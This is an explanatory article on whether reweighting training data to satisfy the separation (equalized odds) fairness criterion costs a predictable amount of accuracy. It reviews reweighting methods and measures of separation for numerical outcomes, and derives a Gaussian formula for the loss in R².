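# Does correcting training data for separation cost a predictable amount of accuracy?

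## What separation asks for, and how its cost in accuracy is measured

Institutions use statistical models to predict outcomes for individual people, such as a student's grades, a patient's medical costs, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. These models can err in different ways for different groups, and separation is one of the main criteria researchers use to check for this. Separation requires that a model's predictions be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same true outcome. The sensitive attribute is the trait or group membership, such as race, sex or age, across which researchers measure disparity.

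One way to pursue separation is pre-processing, or changing the training data or its weights before fitting a model. Reweighting, a common form of pre-processing, gives each training example a weight so that group and recorded outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. A model trained on the corrected data may predict less accurately than one trained on the original data. An institution considering the correction would want to know in advance how much accuracy it would lose, but it is not clear that anyone can predict this.

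One example comes from a 1991 Law School Admission Council survey of students at 163 law schools in the United States. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists two prediction tasks for the data: whether a candidate passes the bar exam, and the student's average grade in the first year. The version that *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) describes has 22,407 students, 88.2% of them white and 6% African-American. In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) predict the first-year grade from the student's admission test score, family income, full-time status, race, gender and type of law school. They treat race as the sensitive attribute. Suppose a school used that prediction to admit applicants. If the prediction violated separation, Black and white students who go on to earn the same grades would tend to receive different predictions.

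### Separation, equalized odds and demographic parity

Separation requires a model's prediction Ŷ to be independent of the sensitive attribute A given the true outcome Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be the same in every group. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model marks positive, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom it marks positive.

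Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named this condition equalized odds. Their definition covers outcomes of any kind, but Xi and Yu use that name only for yes-or-no outcomes and call the general condition "separation", which is clearer. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea to a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick on educational testing, where researchers had spent the previous decade studying whether test scores predict grades fairly for Black and white students.

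Unlike separation, demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute without conditioning on the true outcome Y. The two criteria diverge when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, or its average outcome when the outcome is a number.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 students in one group and 30 of the 100 in another will pass their first year. A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it predicts a pass for 60% of one group and 30% of the other, so it fails demographic parity. To reach parity at a common rate of 45%, a model would have to predict failure for 15 students who will pass and a pass for 15 who will fail. Any other common rate would also require at least 30 mistakes among the 200 students.

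The same conflict arises with imperfect predictors. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) shows that the two criteria cannot hold together when base rates differ and the prediction is at all related to the outcome. For yes-or-no predictions under equalized odds, the gap between the groups' rates of positive prediction equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the model for the students above has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, it predicts a pass for 56% of one group and 38% of the other. This 18-point gap closes only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which would make the predictions useless for telling who will pass.

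Different base rates are therefore enough to make demographic parity reduce accuracy. Separation reduces accuracy for another reason: real models are imperfect. When the evidence about a student is weak, the most accurate prediction is close to the average for similar students, so predictions differ between groups whose averages differ. Suppose that average grades are 3.2 in one group and 2.8 in the other, that grades and predictions follow bell curves, and that the best available model uses group membership and accounts for half of the variation within each group. Students whose true grade is 3.0 will then receive an average prediction of 3.1 in the first group and 2.9 in the second. The gap is the unexplained share of the variation times the difference in group averages, or 0.5 × 0.4. It shrinks as the model improves and disappears if the model is perfect, which fits Hardt and colleagues'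 remark that their criterion becomes easier to achieve as the predictor becomes more accurate.

All of this assumes that recorded outcomes are accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which also uses the law school data, cautions that admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades may all reflect social bias. Data have label bias when recorded outcomes differ from true outcomes in a way that depends on group. A model that predicted biased grades perfectly would satisfy separation with respect to those grades and reproduce their bias. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept this objection in their textbook chapter *Classification*, but add that it applies equally to training any model on such a target.

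### Mean squared error and R²

For numerical outcomes the usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. R-squared (R²) compares that error with the error from predicting the average outcome for everyone, which is the variance of the outcome:

R² = 1 − MSE / Var(Y)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, one that does no better than always predicting the average outcome has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) point out in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE* that an MSE of 0.7 alone could belong to an excellent model or a poor one, because MSE depends on the scale of the outcome. Converting grades from a 4-point scale to a 100-point scale multiplies the MSE by 625 and leaves R² unchanged.

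The accuracy cost of a correction is the rise in MSE, or the fall in R², from the unconstrained model to the corrected one on the same test data. The unconstrained model is the most accurate model fitted without any fairness correction. The identity implies that the fall in R² equals the rise in MSE divided by the variance of the outcome, so a cost can look trivial on one measure and serious on the other. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 0.04 and a correction raises the MSE from 0.020 to 0.024. A table that rounds to two decimals would show both as 0.02, but R² has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40, and the model has lost a fifth of its explanatory power. If the variance were 1, the same rise in MSE would lower R² by only 0.004, for example from 0.500 to 0.496.

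On any one test set the variance is fixed, so R² falls whenever MSE rises. Chicco and colleagues point out that ordering models by R² therefore gives exactly the reverse of ordering them by MSE.

Published figures, however, are often averages over several random splits of the data, and averages can break the rule slightly. For example, a correction might lower the MSE by 0.002 on a test set with a variance of 0.10 and raise it by 0.003 on one with a variance of 0.20. Average MSE then rises by 0.0005, but average R² also rises, by 0.0025, because the improvement came where the variance was smaller. In *The out-of-sample R²*, Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) distinguish this averaging from pooling, which combines the squared errors from all the splits before computing a single R². They also observe that researchers usually report R² without a standard error, which makes it hard to tell a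 small accuracy cost from noise.

Readers can also use the identity to check a published table. Dividing the MSE by 1 − R² gives the variance of the test outcomes, which should be nearly the same for every model tested on the same data. In Xi and Yu's law school results, it is about 0.154 for the uncorrected model and 0.162 for one of the two reweighted models, and both MSE and R² are higher for the reweighted one. Xi and Yu average over 20 random halves of the data, but with a dataset of that size the variance should barely change from one half to another, so averaging is unlikely to explain the gap. Some other difference in how the figures were produced seems more likely, so the R² column for that dataset deserves some caution.

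### Measuring a violation when the outcome is a number

A loss of accuracy means little unless we also know how much disparity fell. For yes-or-no outcomes, measuring disparity mostly means counting the errors in each group, but even then a summary score can mislead. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) add the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates and halve the absolute value of the sum, so gaps of opposite sign offset each other. Xi and Yu describe COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as having a false positive rate about 20% higher and a false negative rate about 20% lower for Black defendants than for white ones. If those are percentage points, the formula gives a score of about zero.

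Separation is harder to check for numerical outcomes, because few students share exactly the same grade and there are no ready-made cells to count. Hutchinson and Mitchell report a shortcut that Richard Darlington set out in 1971, which requires the correlation between group and prediction to equal the correlation between group and outcome times the correlation between prediction and outcome. If those last two are 0.2 and 0.7, the correlation between group and prediction should be 0.14, whereas demographic parity would require zero. The shortcut is equivalent to separation only if the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. It misses, for example, a model whose predictions are right on average for both groups but far more scattered for one of them.

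Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, check for separation by training two extra classifiers to predict a person's group. The first uses only the true outcome, while the second also uses the prediction of the model being examined. If separation holds, that prediction adds no further information about group, so the two classifiers do equally well. If the second classifier does better, that is evidence of a violation.

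Steinberg and colleagues turn that advantage into a number in two ways. The density ratio expresses how much likelier a given prediction is for a member of group 1 than for a member of group 0 with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ | A=1, Y) / P(Ŷ | A=0, Y)

By Bayes' rule, this equals the odds of belonging to group 1 given both the outcome and the prediction, divided by the odds given the outcome alone. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of belonging to group 1 given their grade, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a one in three chance given both their grade and the prediction, which is odds of 1 to 2. The ratio for that student is 2. The reported figure is the average ratio over the test set, and separation corresponds to a value of 1.

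The alternative is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about group beyond what the outcome already reveals. For each person, one divides the probability that the classifier using both outcome and prediction assigns to the person's actual group by the probability that the outcome-only classifier assigns to it. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the conditional mutual information. Steinberg and colleagues then divide by the uncertainty about group that remains once the outcome is known, so their measure runs from 0 (separation) to 1 (outcome and prediction together determine group). Xi and Yu leave out this division, so their values are not on the same scale.

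Steinberg and colleagues tested the measures on a simulation of 1,000 people with mock predictions. When the predictions treated both groups alike, the density ratio was 1.02 and the normalised mutual information was within 0.01 of zero. Shifting the average prediction for one group raised them to 9.7 and 0.89. When the groups differed only in the spread of their predictions, the values were 1.73 and 0.32, so both measures detect the kind of violation that comparing averages misses.

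Both measures depend on the quality of the extra classifiers. A low score can mean that the model satisfies separation or that the classifier was too weak to find the violation, and Steinberg and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which. With the density ratio, a single person with an extreme estimated probability can also dominate the average, and violations in opposite directions can cancel out.

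In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) scored 22 prediction models for separation on each of three datasets, changing only the method used to estimate the density ratio. Ordinary logistic regression and two close variants ranked the models almost identically. A more flexible classifier, kernel logistic regression with a polynomial kernel, ranked them differently. The correlation between its rankings and those from logistic regression was 0.39 on the law school data and about zero on the crime rate and insurance charge datasets. Which of two models looks fairer can therefore depend on the classifier used to measure separation.

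Mutual information is less sensitive to extreme values than the density ratio because it uses logarithms, and Steinberg and colleagues found it more numerically robust. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) compares a fast estimator of mutual information with near-exact values in 100 simulated scenarios and finds it about as good as slower methods. A correction that improves both measures is therefore more convincing than one that improves only the density ratio.

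Xi and Yu extend the mutual information measure to numeric sensitive attributes, such as age or the racial make-up of a town, by replacing the classifiers with linear regressions. Their equations are inconsistent, because the baseline regression should predict the attribute from the true outcome but, as printed, uses the model's prediction. Taken literally, the printed version measures sufficiency, a different criterion that requires the outcome to be independent of the attribute given the prediction.

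### Four meanings of "predictable"

The loss of accuracy is predictable in the weakest sense if we know its direction. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that the average outcome given a person's features is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, and that when base rates differ, the optimal predictor will generally have unequal error rates. For the optimal predictor across a whole population, forcing these rates to be equal therefore cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it. A model fitted to a limited sample is not optimal, so a correction could happen to improve its accuracy.

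A lower bound would be more informative, because it would give the minimum loss that no method can avoid. In the example of the 200 students, the base rates alone imply that demographic parity requires at least 30 mistakes. Base rates alone can't give such a bound for separation, since a perfect predictor satisfies it without losing accuracy. Any minimum must also depend on how much the available features reveal about the outcome. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds, and it also satisfies separation for numerical outcomes. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of zero, so a model never has to lose more than its unconstrained R² to achieve full separation.

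An even more useful tool would be a formula for calculating the accuracy loss before fitting a model, using summary statistics such as base rates, variances and correlations. del Barrio and colleagues, who speak of a "price for fairness", derive the best predictor under equality of odds for a linear model with normally distributed variables, the sort of setting where a formula is possible. But real data may not fit those assumptions. Reweighting may also fail to produce the best fair predictor, and so could lose more accuracy than the formula implies or leave part of the violation in place.

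Finally, the cost might be predictable only in the sense that an analyst can estimate it on the data at hand, by training models with and without the correction and comparing them on held-out cases. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, Hardt and colleagues show how to find the best equalized-odds predictor obtainable by adjusting an existing model's outputs, without retraining. The analyst solves a small optimisation problem with four unknowns, using only the joint frequencies of prediction, group and outcome. The result applies to one model in one population, and to a correction made after training rather than to the training data. The analyst would need further data to learn whether such an estimate holds for next year's applicants or at another school.

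## How reweighting is meant to produce separation

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts and leaves the learning method alone. The standard weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They wanted to train ordinary classifiers on data in which one group had received more favourable outcomes than another. An example from group a with outcome y receives the weight

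W(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Each weight is the share of the data that a combination of group and outcome would make up if the two were independent, divided by the share it actually makes up. Combinations that are rarer than independence implies therefore have weights above 1, and more common ones have weights below 1.

Suppose a training set contains 100 people. Group one has 60 members, 30 with a positive outcome, and group two has 40 members, 10 with a positive outcome. The overall base rate is 40%, so if group and outcome were unrelated, we would expect 24 positives in group one and 16 in group two.

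| Group | Outcome | People | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Positive | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| One | Negative | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Two | Positive | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Two | Negative | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

After reweighting, the 30 positives in group one count as 24 people and the 30 negatives as 36, which gives a weighted base rate of 40%. In group two, the 10 positives count as 16 people and the 30 negatives as 24, which is also 40%. Group sizes and the overall base rate stay the same.

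The learning method then minimises the weighted sum of errors, so an error on a positive member of group two counts twice as much as the same error on a positive member of group one. For methods that cannot take weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, dropping some records and duplicating others until each combination reaches its expected size.

In the original data, the odds of a positive outcome are 1 to 1 in group one and 1 to 3 in group two. Suppose that in both groups a certain test result is three times as common among people with a positive outcome as among those with a negative one. Someone with that result has a 75% chance of a positive outcome in group one and a 50% chance in group two, and an accurate model that uses group membership will predict those probabilities. In the weighted data, the odds before the test result is considered are 2 to 3 in both groups, so a model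 trained on that data predicts 67% for anyone with that result.

### Weights for numerical outcomes

Simple counts do not work for numerical outcomes because exact values rarely repeat. Sorting grades into bins would require an analyst to choose where each bin begins and ends. Xi and Yu avoid this choice in their November 2025 method, FairReweighing, by replacing counts with estimates of density, or how closely the data cluster around a given value.

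Xi and Yu offer two ways to estimate the density at a given value. The radius-neighbours method counts the training examples within a fixed distance of that value. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every training example and adds up the curves' heights at that value. With either method, Xi and Yu estimate the density of the attribute, the density of the outcome and their joint density, then combine them in Kamiran and Calders's formula to get the weights. The analyst can then train any model that accepts weights. When group and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the estimates reduce to counts, and Xi and Yu obtained the same results as with the original weights.

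The formula is equivalent to P(y) / P(y | a), the density of an outcome in the whole dataset divided by its density within the group. If a grade of 3.5 is half as common in one group as in the dataset overall, members of that group with that grade get a weight of 2. Weights can therefore become very large where a group has few members near a given outcome, which is also where density is hardest to estimate. A handful of people can then strongly influence the model.

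Density estimates can cover several variables at once, so FairReweighing can handle numeric attributes such as age and combinations such as race and sex. The estimates depend on the chosen radius or on the width of the bell curves, which Xi and Yu set by cross-validation. They acknowledge that a poor density estimate can undermine the method and that this can be hard to detect.

### The proof and its main assumption

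Xi and Yu's Proposition 1 states that a model trained with FairReweighing satisfies separation on its training data, provided that the other features X are independent of the sensitive attribute A given the outcome Y. The proof starts by multiplying the share of each kind of person in the data by that person's weight:

P(x, a, y) W(a, y) = P(a) P(y) P(x | a, y)

Under the assumption, P(x | a, y) equals P(x | y), so the right-hand side becomes P(a) P(x, y). In the weighted data, group is therefore independent of the features and the outcome, so knowing a person's group no longer helps to predict the outcome, and the model's prediction depends only on x. The assumption also implies that, among people with the same true outcome, x has the same distribution in every group. The predictions therefore do too, which is separation.

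The proof assumes that the model reproduces the full distribution of outcomes for each kind of person, but a linear regression predicts only an average. The conclusion still holds for linear regression because, with enough data, it assigns a coefficient of zero to a variable that is unrelated to everything else. In a finite sample, all of this is only approximately true.

However, if the features are independent of group given the outcome, as assumed, any prediction based on those features alone satisfies separation, with or without weights. An analyst could therefore delete the sensitive attribute instead of reweighting. In large samples, this would produce the same model, because the weights leave the joint distribution of features and outcomes, P(x, y), unchanged. In the test result example, deleting group membership also leads to a prediction of 67% for everyone. Under this assumption,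 reweighting reduces accuracy by exactly as much as deleting group membership does.

Real data will often violate the assumption. For the law school data, it would require Black and white students with the same first-year grade to have the same distribution of admission test scores, family incomes and types of law school. The assumption is more plausible when the outcome causes the features, as when a disease produces the same symptoms in everyone who has it.

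Weights that depend only on group and outcome may achieve nothing when the assumption fails. Suppose that the only feature of the 100 people is whether they score high or low on a test. In group one, 80% of people with a positive outcome score high, as do 20% of people with a negative outcome. In group two, these figures are 60% and 10%. A model that knows each person's group and score would estimate the following chances of a positive outcome:

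| Group and score | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Group one, high | 80% | 73% |
| Group one, low | 20% | 14% |
| Group two, high | 67% | 80% |
| Group two, low | 13% | 23% |

If the model predicts a positive outcome whenever its chance exceeds 50%, it makes the same predictions in both columns, so the true positive rates remain 80% and 60%, and the false positive rates remain 20% and 10%. The weights have equalised the base rates, but the test still identifies a larger share of positives in group one.

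Xi and Yu report that FairReweighing did not fully remove violations of separation in some of their experiments, which they suggest is probably due to differences between the training and test data. A failure of the independence assumption would also leave some violations in place, and collecting more data would not fix that failure.

### FairBalance and the average odds difference

In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) work out which training-data weights a yes-or-no classifier would need to satisfy separation. To simplify the algebra, they replace the true positive rate with c₁, the average predicted probability of a positive outcome among people who have one, and the false positive rate with c₀, the same average among people who do not.

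A logistic regression with an intercept balances its errors, so that the weighted total by which it underestimates the positives equals the weighted total by which it overestimates the negatives. Yu and colleagues assume that this also holds within each group:

weighted positives × (1 − c₁) = weighted negatives × c₀

Equalized odds requires c₁ and c₀ to be the same in every group. The ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives must then also be the same, so Yu and colleagues conclude that equalized odds requires equal weighted class distributions. In the original data on 100 people, this ratio is 1 in group one and 1/3 in group two. If c₁ were 0.8 in both groups, c₀ would have to be 0.20 in group one and about 0.07 in group two, which violates equalized odds.

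This condition is necessary only for imperfect models, because a perfect model has c₁ = 1 and c₀ = 0, which satisfies the equation whatever the ratio. The errors are certain to balance within each group only if the model has a separate term for each group. Without such terms, a logistic regression balances its errors across the whole dataset, so one group's overestimates can offset another's underestimates.

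Kamiran and Calders's weights meet the condition because they bring every group to the overall base rate. But equal ratios do not guarantee equalized odds. Yu and colleagues show that if each group has a 1:1 balance of weighted positives and negatives, the equation reduces to c₁ + c₀ = 1 for every group. This makes the average odds difference zero, which is half the sum of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

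An average odds difference of zero is much weaker than equalized odds, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose c₁ and c₀ are 0.8 and 0.2 in one group but 0.6 and 0.4 in the other. Both pairs add up to 1, so the average odds difference is zero, but the model separates positives from negatives far better in the first group. The guarantee also covers only the average predicted probabilities on the training data, not yes-or-no decisions or new cases. Yu and colleagues found that gaps among people with positive outcomes often remained even on the training data.

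To reach the 1:1 balance, FairBalance weights each person by the size of their group divided by the number of group members with the same outcome. In the example, everyone in group one gets a weight of 2, while in group two positives get 4 and negatives get 1.33. Group one then has 60 weighted positives and 60 weighted negatives, and group two has 40 of each.

This balance can reduce accuracy even when every group has the same base rate, because it changes the overall base rate. In the example, it raises that rate from 40% to 50%, and it would make a disease that affects 5% of patients appear to affect half of them. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk for most patients. Kamiran and Calders's weights avoid this problem because they preserve the overall base rate.

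### Do the weights aim at demographic parity or separation?

Researchers disagree about which criterion these weights serve. Kamiran and Calders designed them for demographic parity, defining discrimination as the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. They reason that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is likely to discriminate less, and they test this by experiment but do not prove it. Xi and Yu apply the same formula to separation. The documentation for AIF360, a fairness toolkit that IBM launched, describes the purpose of reweighting only as "to ensure fairness", without specifying a criterion.

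Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, argue that the weights act as a demographic parity intervention even when people use them to reduce gaps in error rates. They point out that for a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighting is equivalent to shifting the logarithm of each group's predicted odds by

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | group)

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. The identity holds in large samples if the model is correctly specified. Each group's predictions move towards the overall base rate. In the example of 100 people, the weights multiply the odds by 2/3 in group one and by 2 in group two. The smaller group moves further because the overall base rate lies closer to that of the larger group.

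This account of the mechanism is right, but equal base rates in the training data do not imply equal rates of positive prediction in use. In the weighted data, group and outcome are independent, so predictions that satisfy separation are also independent of group. In the real population, the base rates are still 50% and 25%, so any informative model that satisfies separation will predict a positive outcome more often in group one.

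Unlike Xi and Yu, Ionescu and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the features are entirely unrelated to group. Deleting group membership would then produce demographic parity, but reweighting only reduced the gap in positive predictions from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when one group had a lower base rate. The gap in false negative rates shrank much more, from 15.8 to 2.6 points. Reweighting therefore did more to equalise this error rate than positive predictions, although equalized odds would also require equal false positive rates.

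The weights guarantee that group and outcome are independent in the training data, but they don't seem to target either criterion directly. Their effect on predictions depends on how the features relate to group, so an analyst who wants separation has to measure it after training.

Another argument for reweighting relies on neither criterion. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers data in which some positive members of one group are mislabelled as negative. If the groups' true base rates are equal, giving more weight to the recorded positives in that group restores the correct proportions, and under certain conditions training then recovers the most accurate classifier for the true outcomes. Enforcing equalized odds on the biased data does not recover this classifier, because even a perfect classifier would mark the mislabelled people as positive, and they would count as false positives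 in that group alone.

### Other corrections aimed at separation

Some methods do not need the features to be independent of group given the outcome, because they directly target the relationship between prediction, group and outcome. In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) create a random substitute for each person's sensitive attribute, called a fair dummy, which they draw using the group proportions among people with the same outcome. In the example of 100 people, 30 of the 40 positives belong to group one, so each positive's dummy has a 75% chance of being group one. The chance is 50% for each negative.

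The draw does not use the model's prediction, so the prediction is independent of the dummy given the outcome. Romano and colleagues prove that separation holds if and only if replacing the real attribute with the dummy does not change the joint distribution of attribute, outcome and prediction. They therefore train a second model to distinguish real attributes from dummies, and add a penalty to the main model's loss that grows as the second model gets better at this. A parameter λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

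The method works for numerical outcomes. Yu and colleagues list it as pre-processing, but it leaves the original data in place and changes the training objective. Romano and colleagues note that this kind of training can be sensitive to its settings and needs careful tuning.

Drawing fair dummies requires estimating how the attribute is distributed at each outcome, which is difficult for several attributes at once. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, instead shuffle the existing attributes among people. They favour shuffles that keep the observed outcomes likely, so they need only a model that predicts the outcome from the attributes. This is usually easier because there is one outcome to predict, however many attributes there are.

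Other methods stay closer to reweighting but adjust the weights in response to measured disparities. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a procedure that starts with equal weights, trains a classifier and measures how far each group's true and false positive rates depart from the overall rates. It then updates the weights and retrains, repeating the cycle a set number of times. *FairBatch* (2020) describes a method that makes such adjustments during a single training run. Among people with the same outcome, it changes how often training draws examples from each group, with the aim of equalising the groups' average losses.

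In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove that changing the share of each combination of group and outcome can make ordinary training yield the most accurate classifier possible at a chosen level of disparity, and they derive the proportions needed. Disparity can mean a gap in positive predictions, true positive rates or false positive rates. The correct proportions depend on which gap the analyst wants to limit and by how much. Kamiran and Calders's formula takes neither as an input, so there is no general reason to expect its weights to give the most accurate classifier for the disparity that remains.

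Weights can also vary among people who share a group and an outcome. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary classifier. They then estimate how each example affects the model's loss in each group, using influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if one example counted for less.

One version of IFFair gives the same reduced weight to every example whose removal would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's. Another version sets a separate weight for each example that worsens the disparity. Yang and colleagues then retrain the classifier in both cases. Because the weights apply to individual examples, they can change what the model learns about the features as well as the base rates.

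The single-weight version also lets the analyst set the largest acceptable fall in a measure such as accuracy, then searches for the lowest disparity within that limit. The analyst therefore does not have to predict the maximum loss, although the limit may not hold on new data. Kamiran and Calders's weights and FairReweighing have no comparable setting. Xi and Yu regard this as an advantage because there is no trade-off to tune, but the analyst also cannot control how much the correction reduces accuracy.

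## What mathematics says the cost must be

An analyst who uses reweighting cannot choose how much accuracy to give up, so it would help to know the smallest loss possible under separation. This is easiest to work out when the features X, the sensitive attribute A and the outcome Y jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The average of each variable is then a linear function of the others, and uncorrelated variables are independent.

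### The constraint in the Gaussian case

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that for Gaussian data the predictor with the lowest squared error among those that satisfy separation is linear. They also prove that a linear predictor f satisfies separation exactly when

Cov(f, A) Var(Y) = Cov(f, Y) Cov(A, Y)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables move together. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations turns this into Darlington's 1971 shortcut for checking separation. The constraint is a single linear equation in the model's coefficients, so finding the best predictor that meets it is hardly more difficult than ordinary regression.

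del Barrio and colleagues use the same constraint to work out the coefficients. With one feature, their predictor is f = β₀A + βX, and the constraint requires

β₀ = −βC, where C = [Cov(X, A) Var(Y) − Cov(A, Y) Cov(X, Y)] / [Var(A) Var(Y) − Cov(A, Y)²]

C is how much X rises with A among people with the same outcome. A predictor that satisfies separation has to subtract this amount, so it uses X − CA. But del Barrio and colleagues print β₀ = βC, without the minus sign, in both the proposition and its proof, and the mistake carries over into their formula for β.

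The missing sign makes a large difference. Suppose X, Y and A each have a variance of 1, A has a correlation of 0.5 with both X and Y, and X and Y have a correlation of 0.7. C is then 0.2, and the unconstrained model has an R² of 0.52. The correct predictor uses X − 0.2A and has an R² of 0.43. The printed formula uses X + 0.2A and has an R² of 0.516, but its predictions have a covariance of 0.45 with A, and separation would require 0.26. An analyst using the printed formula would conclude that separation barely reduces accuracy, even though the predictor still violates separation.

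### A formula for the accuracy cost

Neither paper gives a formula for the loss of accuracy, but one can be derived from the constraint in a few steps. A and Y are each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and r is the correlation between them. P is the best predictor of Y from X and A together, and R² is the share of the variance in Y that P explains.

The errors of P are uncorrelated with all the features, because otherwise a small adjustment would make P more accurate. P therefore has variance R² and covariance r with A, and any linear predictor f has the same covariance with P as with Y. The constraint is now Cov(f, A) = r Cov(f, Y), so f must be uncorrelated with A − rP.

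The best predictor that meets this condition is P minus the part of P that A − rP accounts for. The accuracy cost is the variance of the part removed, which is the squared covariance of P and A − rP divided by the variance of A − rP. The covariance is r(1 − R²) and the variance is 1 − 2r² + r²R², so

cost in R² = r²(1 − R²)² / (1 − 2r² + r²R²)

Subtracting this from R² and simplifying gives the R-squared that remains under separation:

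R²(sep) = (R² − r²) / (1 − 2r² + r²R²)

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be uncorrelated with A itself. Removing the part of P that A accounts for leaves an R-squared of R² − r².

The following table shows the results when A alone accounts for a quarter of the variation in the outcome, so that r² = 0.25:

| Unconstrained R² | R² under separation | R² under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
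| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Demographic parity lowers accuracy by 0.25 in every row, however good the model is. Separation lowers it by 0.21 in the first row, 0.07 in the second and 0.003 in the third, because the loss depends on the square of the unexplained share of the variation. Under separation, a weak model therefore loses most of its explanatory power and an excellent one loses almost none. Improving the features makes the unconstrained model more accurate and also reduces the accuracy lost to the correction.

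The loss of accuracy is also small when the attribute is only weakly correlated with the outcome. If r is 0.2 and the unconstrained R² is 0.5, separation lowers R² by only 0.011. A published experiment may therefore find a negligible loss because group and outcome were weakly correlated in its data, and the same method could lose much more accuracy on other data.

The formula needs only r, which an analyst can compute from the data before fitting anything, and R², which comes from an ordinary unconstrained model. In the Gaussian case, the analyst can therefore predict the loss of accuracy before applying a correction. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the predictor itself can also be calculated from A, Y and the unconstrained predictions, without the other features. Their proof does not require Gaussian data, so the formula always gives the loss for the best linear predictor that meets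 the covariance constraint. In non-Gaussian data, however, meeting that constraint may not be enough for separation.

A partial correction loses much less accuracy than a full one. Subtracting half of the part that separation would remove from P eliminates half of the excess covariance with A, but the loss is only a quarter as large. In the second row of the table, it would be 0.018 instead of 0.072.

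Xu (2026) proves a more general version of this pattern in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, using mutual information to measure both accuracy and the violation of separation. If the institution may choose at random between predictors and record which one it used, the best achievable accuracy is a concave function of the permitted violation. Each further reduction in the violation then lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as an earlier reduction of the same size.

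Xu uses this result to suggest a quick estimate of the accuracy lost. The analyst fits one model with the sensitive attribute and one without it, then compares their accuracy and violations. Suppose the first model has an accuracy of 0.30 and a violation of 0.05, and the second has 0.27 and 0.02. Extending the line through these points to zero violation puts accuracy under full separation at 0.25 at most. This is a true upper limit only if both models are the best available at their level of violation, which is hard to verify.

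### Reweighting reaches the optimum in the Gaussian case

The formula describes the best predictor that satisfies separation, and reweighting need not find it. For Gaussian data it does, provided that the sensitive attribute is among the model's features. To see why, write the features as

X = cA + dY + E

where E is noise that is independent of both A and Y. The weights depend only on A and Y, so they make those two variables independent but leave c, d and the noise unchanged. A regression on the weighted data can use A to subtract cA from the features, which leaves dY + E. After that, A contains no further information about the outcome, and the regression has no other use for it. The resulting model predicts from X − cA.

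In the original population, X − cA still equals dY + E. It depends on A only through Y, so the predictions satisfy separation. Any linear predictor that satisfies separation has to use this combination, because any other would still depend on A given Y. The weights also leave the joint distribution of X − cA and Y unchanged, so the weighted regression gives it the same coefficients as the best fair predictor does. In the numerical example above, reweighting would give a predictor based on X − 0.2A, with an R² of 0.43.

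This argument holds without the assumption behind Xi and Yu's Proposition 1, which amounts to setting c to zero, but it requires A to be one of the model's inputs. If an institution removes race from the features before reweighting, the model cannot subtract cA, and its predictions will generally differ by race among people with the same outcome.

The argument also assumes unlimited data. For a numeric attribute in the Gaussian case, the average squared weight is (1 − r²) / √(1 − 4r²). At a correlation of 0.4 this is 1.4, so by the usual rule of thumb the effective sample size is about 71% of the original. At a correlation of 0.5, the value used in the table, the average squared weight is infinite, and the fitted model may be far from the optimum however large the dataset is.

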